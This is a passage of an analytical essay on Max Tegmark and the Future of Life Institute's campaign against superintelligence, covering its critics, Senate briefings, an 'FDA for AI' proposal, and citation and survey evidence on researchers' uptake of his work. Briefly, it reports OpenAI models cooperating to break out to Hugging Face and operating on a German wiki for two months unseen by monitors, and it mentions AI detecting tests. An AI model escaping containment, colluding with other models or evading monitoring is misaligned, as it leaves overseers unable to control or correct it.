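Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the statement was too vague to turn into policy, and easy to sign because it left out everything difficult, such as who would enforce a prohibition and how. Critics had found the same weakness in the pause letter, and FLI made it worse by cutting a page of demands down to a sentence. But the change gained FLI a much wider range of signatories, who would never have agreed on the details.

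Other critics reject the premise. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral and a former DeepMind researcher, has called the pursuit of human-level AI a "pseudo-religious endeavor" and considers the discussion of extinction ill defined and poorly supported by evidence. He thinks warnings about extreme risks often distract from a nearer danger, that AI could influence how people think and vote. He also suspects large companies of using the warnings to get rules that keep smaller competitors out. He was speaking about such warnings in general, not replying to FLI. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025, had long made similar arguments against fears of extinction.

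Mensch has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but his suspicion of large companies has some basis. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on requirements it says it already meets, while a political fund financed by its president campaigned against state regulation, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). A rule that the biggest developer already meets costs it little and may heavily burden a newcomer. The argument is weaker against a prohibition on superintelligence, which would hurt the largest developers most. If they saw it as a way to protect their business, their leaders would probably have signed.

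Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that some people also think predictions of doom are advertising for the AI industry, and that society should concentrate on what AI is doing to people now. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors had made this case in 2023. The advertising claim was harder to defend by 2026, because AI had become far more capable and developers had to report real incidents in which their systems escaped restrictions. The other claim is about priorities, and FLI had started to adjust its campaign toward AI's current effects on people.

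### OpenAI's subpoena

A week before the statement came out, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it in recent months, including FLI. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's court battle with Musk. The nonprofits complained that the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation.

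*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. The company wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. FLI did have an old connection to Musk, his 2015 donation, although most of its later money came from Vitalik Buterin. The youth group Encode had a weaker connection but fared worse. In August its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received one subpoena for the organization and another addressed to him personally.

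The subpoenas came before the Statement on Superintelligence was published, so they cannot have been a response to it. They show that OpenAI considered groups like FLI important enough to investigate, or at least useful to its case against Musk. Relations had changed a good deal since 2015, when Ilya Sutskever attended FLI's first conference and helped found OpenAI later that year.

### From Susan Rice to Steve Bannon

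After collecting signatures, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to build something closer to a movement. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation with a budget of several million dollars. The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March. According to FLI's summary, it says people can either let companies replace humans in more and more roles or insist on trustworthy AI that strengthens human abilities and communities.

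The declaration has five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving individual liberty, and holding companies responsible. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. It also asks for safety tests before companies release AI products to consumers, and for criminal liability for executives responsible for prohibited systems or catastrophic harm. Its endorsers included Rice, Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Bengio was the best-known machine learning researcher to endorse it. The organizations behind it ranged from the Progressive Democrats of America to the Congress of Christian Leaders, and included a large union, the American Federation of Teachers. More than a million people had signed by September.

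Teachers worried about chatbots in schools and unions worried about jobs can support most of the declaration without expecting superintelligence, so the coalition is broad but hard to interpret. In 2023, critics had complained that FLI ignored the harms of existing products. The declaration now put such harms next to the threat of losing control. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This project has very little to do with the argument of *Life 3.0*.

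By 2026, FLI was trying to persuade a different audience. AI researchers had dominated the organizing committee of its first conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015. At its 2026 conference in New Orleans, technologists met ethicists, policymakers and faith leaders to discuss "what it means to keep the future human" and to set goals for a pro-human movement.

### Washington

Tegmark spent part of 2026 on Capitol Hill, usually at the invitation of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. On 29 April he joined a 75-minute public discussion there with David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two Chinese experts who took part online, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sanders compared the industry to "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*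 (2026). Krueger and Zeng both graded AI companies that summer as reviewers for FLI's Index.

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere. FLI's statement, by contrast, allows for the ban to end. Russell's description of the FLI statement as a demand for safety measures would not fit the Sanders bill.

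Two weeks later, Tegmark, Hinton and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra privately briefed senators of both parties. A series of incidents involving OpenAI's models had prompted the briefing. The models had worked together to break out and reach Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had then used a German wiki for two months. Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web reported that no monitoring system had caught the wiki activity; two outside researchers found it by searching the internet. Tegmark had argued for years from what future systems might do, and he could now cite actual incidents.

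No company was due to speak. At the Senate's 2023 forums on AI, by contrast, senators had asked technology executives which rules they could accept. The Next Web described the three speakers as having no direct stake in how the rules are written. This description is generous to Tegmark, whose organization lobbies for particular rules, though he does not stand to make money from them.

It is unclear how many senators he persuaded. The ban on superintelligence had moved from an open letter to a legislative proposal within a year, but the senators most likely to pass a law, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, were drafting a narrower bill on catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats. Semafor found growing support for that bill in both parties, and AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft. Sanders was taking a stricter position.

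### An "FDA for AI"

Three days after the planned date of the briefing, Tegmark told Fox News Digital that he wanted an "FDA for AI". *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) also reports that he thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. He had just seen the Senate briefing and a conference that featured both Sanders and Bannon.

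The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. The manufacturer has to show that the medicine is safe and works before selling it; the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro had already used the comparison in 2023, for chips that would not run unproved code. A similar licensing system for AI would combine the main parts of FLI's position. Developers would have to show that their AI is controllable, which may be feasible for a tool that does one job in medicine, energy or education, the kind FLI says it welcomes. Nobody can yet show this for a superintelligence, so nobody would get a licence to build one.

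The analogy is weak on testing. Drug companies give the medicine to one group of patients and a placebo to another, and regulators broadly agree on how to read the results. There is no accepted trial for whether an AI is controllable, and a capable system might detect that it was being tested. The risks also begin at different times, since a pill in a laboratory can't hurt anyone but an AI could escape before the company tries to sell it. Companies would therefore need a licence before training an AI or using it internally, much as researchers need the FDA's permission before testing an experimental drug on people. The most capable models are general and improve step by step, so officials would have to decide when a useful tool had become something the law forbids.

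Tegmark's tone has hardened along with his demands. "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff," he said in July, when FLI released the Index. In a November episode of FLI's podcast, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*, he returned to the danger of losing control of AI.

### Whether the coalition cost him support among researchers

No available evidence shows that Tegmark lost colleagues' respect by campaigning with Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Bengio, Russell and Hinton, the most eminent researchers on his side, continued to support him or increased their support. Bengio endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, as did Bannon and Beck, and Hinton went to the Senate with Tegmark a year after signing the statement. Few of the Index's reviewers left between the winter and summer editions, and the three highest-ranked companies kept answering its survey.

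These people had mostly accepted that AI was dangerous before FLI sought evangelical and populist allies, so their continued support is weak evidence of how others reacted. LeCun and Mensch disagreed with Tegmark about the risk, and the coalition gave them no new reason to disagree. Nobody appears to have asked the researchers who matter most for this question, those in between who might have listened to Tegmark as a physicist with a research agenda but are put off by his campaign and its slogan.

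## How far machine learning researchers took up the work

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few large conferences, where reviewers accept a minority of the papers. Tegmark's group regularly had papers accepted. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted the group's first grokking paper in 2022 and its paper on the quantization model of scaling in 2023. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's work on space and time for 2024, and the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted Marks and Tegmark's work on truth for its first meeting that year. In 2025, ICLR chose the paper on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) for an oral presentation, which few accepted papers get.

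Reviewers at these conferences do not see the authors' names, so MIT's reputation should matter less to them than to a journalist or a donor. It may still matter a little, because the group posts its papers online before review and a reviewer may recognize one. Acceptance shows that a few specialists found the work sound and interesting, but not that anyone used it.

In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues cited the main papers on provable safety as preprints. This is only weak evidence of rejection, since they cited the KAN paper as a preprint too. But a manifesto with no experiments is poorly suited to conferences that mostly judge experiments and theorems.

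### What the field's reviews cite

Total citation counts are a poor guide to Tegmark's influence on AI safety, since they give equal weight to a paper that prices catastrophe bonds with a KAN and one that looks for deception in a language model. Reviews of mechanistic interpretability provide a narrower test, because their authors choose the work a newcomer to that field should know.

Sharkey and colleagues cite 11 papers with Tegmark among the authors. He and Eric Michaud helped write that review, so all 11 are self-citations in the strict sense. However, a 2024 review of the field by researchers outside his group cites 14, so he did not need to be a coauthor to appear often. Sorting both sets by subject shows what changed:

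| Subject | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside language models | 2 | 4 |
| Networks designed or trained to be readable | 2 | 2 |
| Extracting programs from networks | 1 | 1 |
| Grokking and scaling | 6 | 1 |
| Provable or guaranteed safety | 2 | 2 |
| Access for outside auditors | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

Eight papers appear in both lists. Most of those that drop out are about grokking and scaling, where only the quantization model remains. Sharkey and colleagues cite the account by Neel Nanda's team as an example of a network that solves modular addition in an unexpected way. In their short history of the field, Barez and colleagues also credit Nanda's team, along with later work by Philip Quirke and Barez. This is a reasonable choice, because the algorithm itself is more relevant to a review about mechanisms than a theory of when a network learns it.

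The number of papers on language models rose from two to four, with the addition of the work on truth and a 2024 paper by Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Tegmark about the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce. Gurnee and Tegmark's map of places is in both lists, but it did not become the standard evidence on the question they had raised, whether language models have coherent world models. Sharkey and colleagues cite an earlier study of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello when they mention that dispute.

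Tegmark's group was a visible contributor to the field, but others were more central to it. The 2025 review lists more than two dozen papers and posts by Nanda, who also coauthored the review and so had the same opportunity to cite himself.

The 2025 review cites KANs, alongside sparse decision trees, as an example of systems that are interpretable by design. It cites the auditing paper, which Stephen Casper led with 20 coauthors including Tegmark, to support the point that companies can assess risks better if they understand a model's internals. It cites the two papers on provable and guaranteed safety once, together, for the claim that interpretability could greatly increase people's ability to control AI, not as sources on proof. The 2024 review used those two papers in a way closer to their purpose, citing them to define "well-founded AI", meaning AI with provable guarantees about its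 behavior.

Researchers were still discussing KANs in 2026. Barez and colleagues devote a subsection to them and return to them in the conclusion, where they divide the field into three broad approaches: explaining networks after training, studying how mechanisms form during training, and designing networks that people can read from the start. They cite KANs as an example of the last approach. Interpretability researchers recognize this safety use, but few people have put it into practice because most engineers who adopt KANs have other aims.

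Other researchers also tested the group's less famous ideas. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Tegmark proposed training networks with a penalty on long connections, as if the units had positions in a brain and longer wiring used more resources. The network then tends to separate into visible modules. The next year Jatin Nainani, who was not an author of that paper, examined whether this training helps software that searches for circuits automatically. A follow-up like this is better evidence of uptake than one citation in a long list, because running the method takes time.

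### Whose work it was

Much of the research that others appear to have taken up from Tegmark is Liu's. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and Tegmark is first author of only one of the 11 papers in the 2025 review, the manifesto with Omohundro. Liu is an author of nine of the 14 papers in the 2024 review and first author of six, and he also led the work on KANs.

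A senior author can still make a large difference by choosing problems, finding money and telling a student which results to pursue. Liu's papers closely resemble Tegmark's earlier work with Lin and Rolnick in 2016. They use small networks and simple theories borrowed from physics, and they assume that useful functions have structure. Liu is the student whose research program Tegmark most likely influenced.

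His influence on the other coauthors is harder to establish. Wes Gurnee was already developing probing methods with other people. In 2023 he published a paper with Nanda, the MIT professor Dimitris Bertsimas and others on locating concepts in small groups of neurons. In 2024 he helped show that a language model's refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction in its activations. Tegmark was not a coauthor on either paper. Samuel Marks was at Northeastern University when he and Tegmark wrote about truth. Marks and Michaud then worked with David Bau's group there on a way to trace a model's behavior through sparse autoencoder features.

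Marks and Gurnee both later joined Anthropic, and by the end of 2025 Engels was working with Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Subhash Kantamneni had worked with Tegmark on how language models add numbers before he and Engels led the critical study of sparse autoencoders, with Nanda as the main senior author. Michaud also stayed in the field and contributed to the 2025 review.

These careers are strong evidence that the leading companies value these researchers' skills. Hiring an interpretability researcher means paying for full-time work, which is a much larger commitment than a citation or a signature. But the companies may have hired them for what they learned from Nanda, Bau or each other. A job at Anthropic also doesn't imply agreement with Tegmark's politics. Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to stop work if governments prohibited superintelligence.

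### What would have happened without him

Interpretability research began decades before Tegmark took it up. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread concepts across many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman plotted the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence, using the directions in which the state varied most. Marks and Tegmark made the same kind of plot for true and false statements more than thirty years later. Other researchers in the 1990s turned recurrent networks into finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states. MIPS, the MIT method that turns recurrent networks into Python programs, belongs to the same tradition.

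Linear probes also had a long history before Tegmark's group used them. Language-processing researchers trained many of them, especially between 2016 and 2019, to test whether a network's activations contained information such as parts of speech or sentence length. From 2017, Chris Olah and his colleagues argued in the online journal *Distill* that networks contain features people can understand, and in 2020 they began to describe how these features connect into circuits. Many of the ideas behind today's mechanistic interpretability come from that work. When Gurnee and Tegmark published their map in 2023, the field already had methods and several active groups.

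The argument that others would soon have found the same results is strongest for the language model papers. Several teams were already looking for representations of truth in models' activations, and the Othello study had found a representation of the board position inside a network. Marks and Tegmark brought more care to research that others had started.

A general growth of interest explains the uptake of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) least well. Earlier networks based on the same theorem had not started a wave of research, but other groups began testing the MIT design within two months. Some of the attention may be due to MIT's name or Tegmark's fame, since readers of a preprint can see who wrote it.

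FLI's money could also have helped by paying people in the same field. FLI had supported FAR AI and the team that became METR, and staff from both helped write the 2025 review. There is no sign that the grants bought citations, and both organizations had their own reasons to study AI risk. Another philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, paid for the review. By then, interpretability had several sources of support, including AI companies, and Sharkey and colleagues note how strongly private-sector research teams influence the field.

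In 2023 Tegmark also hosted a conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT, bringing researchers together as he had done for AI safety in Puerto Rico. It may have helped some of his students meet future employers or coauthors, but attendance is weak evidence that researchers took up his work, because people go to conferences to hear each other as much as the host. By the following year the field could meet without him, and researchers from many institutions presented work at a workshop on the subject at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

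### His standing as a scientist

MIT's biographical page lists Tegmark's main subject as "the physics of intelligence", although he still does some cosmology with HERA, a radio astronomy collaboration. He did not try to give up his identity as a physicist. The harshest published criticism of him as a scientist is of his physics, especially his mathematical universe hypothesis.

Machine learning researchers have mostly criticized individual papers, over points such as *Omnigrok*'s ideal weight size or the word "linear" in a title. Such disagreements are normal among colleagues, and the fact that researchers repeated the experiments and argued about a title suggests that they took the work seriously.

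The most dismissive comments from inside the field, especially those of Zac Hatfield-Dodds at Anthropic, were about the proof agenda. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell both co-authored the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. They were also Tegmark's political allies by then, so their support doesn't show what the field as a whole thought, though they probably wouldn't have put their names to a technical paper they thought foolish.

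### What researchers believe about the danger

If Tegmark had persuaded machine learning researchers in general, surveys might show it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in late 2023 and which covered 2,778 researchers. FLI had helped to support AI Impacts with a small grant in 2015.

Each participant received one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They asked for the probability that this would result from:

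- future AI advances, with no time limit
- people's inability to control future advanced AI
- future AI advances within the next 100 years.

A disaster caused by loss of control over AI and an AI disaster within a century are both types of disaster caused by AI advances. A consistent person should therefore never give either of the narrower events a higher probability than the broad one. Any comparison of two surveys, or of two headlines about the same survey, has to account for which question the respondents answered.

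*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 answers to the broad question. Half the researchers answered 5 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent to produce that mean. A typical researcher considered the danger unlikely but did not dismiss it, while a large minority thought it much more probable.

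These figures support Tegmark's claim that the risk deserves attention, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing. They do not show that researchers agree with his remedies, since the same respondents were divided over whether AI progress should be faster or slower. People who choose to answer a long survey about the future of AI may also be more worried about it, or more interested in it, than those who ignore the survey.

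The 2026 study shows how much results can depend on who is asked. It put an adapted version of the broad question to the audience of a public event at Harvard. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5 percent and the median fell in the range from 40 to 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. The study suggests several reasons for the gap. The audience had chosen to come, the groups were different, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The Harvard version also added a qualification to the question and asked people to pick a range instead of writing a number. Someone who judged expert opinion by the people at an event on AI risk, or by FLI's conferences and petitions, would get it badly wrong.

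AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction in both 2022 and 2023, but nobody can credit a change in their answers to Tegmark. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google all came between the two surveys. Any of these could have caused even a large rise in concern, and most researchers experienced all of them. Isolating Tegmark's effect would require surveying the same people before and after they heard his argument, and comparing them with similar people who had not heard it. The closest thing to such a test is the Munk debate, where his side lost three percentage points, but the audience was made up of members of the public and three other speakers were on stage.

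Another survey suggests that FLI's early organizing had limited reach. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), published ten years after the Puerto Rico conference, found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Those who knew least about safety were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Its author thinks that this lack of familiarity significantly influences how people assess the risk, which would mean that teaching researchers the arguments makes them more worried. But it could also be that people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and a survey taken at a single time cannot show which explanation is right.

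### Interpretability, proof and policy compared

Researchers took up the interpretability papers most readily, partly because someone can train a linear probe or a KAN in an afternoon, without a view on superintelligence. The field has accepted the tools from Tegmark's group more fully than his reason for making them. Many researchers do share the hope that understanding networks will make them safer, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested". They also cite others who argue that aiming for complete understanding before deployment may be impractical or even counterproductive. Tegmark's plan to extract what a network has learned requires something close to that understanding.

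Fewer researchers have taken up the proof agenda, but they have done so in more varied ways. Interpretability researchers mostly treat it as a set of questions. In an appendix, Sharkey and colleagues ask whether verification can scale from toy models to the most advanced systems, how much of a network's computation can be reduced to symbolic steps, and how well researchers must understand a network before a proof about it is meaningful. They also ask whether formal guarantees are possible in environments that nobody can formalize, which was Andrew Dickson's main objection to the manifesto. The list is not an independent endorsement, because Tegmark and Michaud are co-authors, but colleagues from Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to include these questions.

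Outside interpretability, researchers who had not worked on the group's vericoding benchmark adopted the term "vericoding" and built harder tests, though for verified software rather than verified AI. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries are bigger achievements in the same area. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted this direction well, but both projects would probably have happened without Tegmark, since formal methods specialists were verifying software long before 2023.

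The policy proposals drew the most signatures but show the least sign of agreement among working researchers. The most eminent researchers disagree about whether to prohibit superintelligence, and FLI found that few current employees of the leading companies had signed its 2025 statement. The survey question about faster or slower progress comes closest to measuring the views of ordinary researchers, but it predates that statement by two years and does not mention a ban. Much has happened since, including actual escapes by AI systems, and opinion in the field may have changed a lot.

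Sharkey and colleagues explain that tools for reading a model's internals could help companies meet their duties under the EU AI Act, such as evaluating the most capable models and reporting serious incidents. FLI had lobbied for the Act to cover those models. But in 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances in interpretability had "resolved" AI's black-box problem. Sharkey and his coauthors call this claim false and describe it as lobbying against regulation. Exaggerating what Tegmark's research has achieved could therefore weaken the case for the policies he supports.

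Better evidence would require different kinds of records. Someone could take a random sample of the works that cite the papers and separate those that use a method from those that mention it in passing. A fair comparison group for the students would be people of similar ability who applied to the group but studied elsewhere. The most useful study of the policy proposals would ask the same machine learning researchers every year whether they support a pause or a ban and, if their answer has changed, why.
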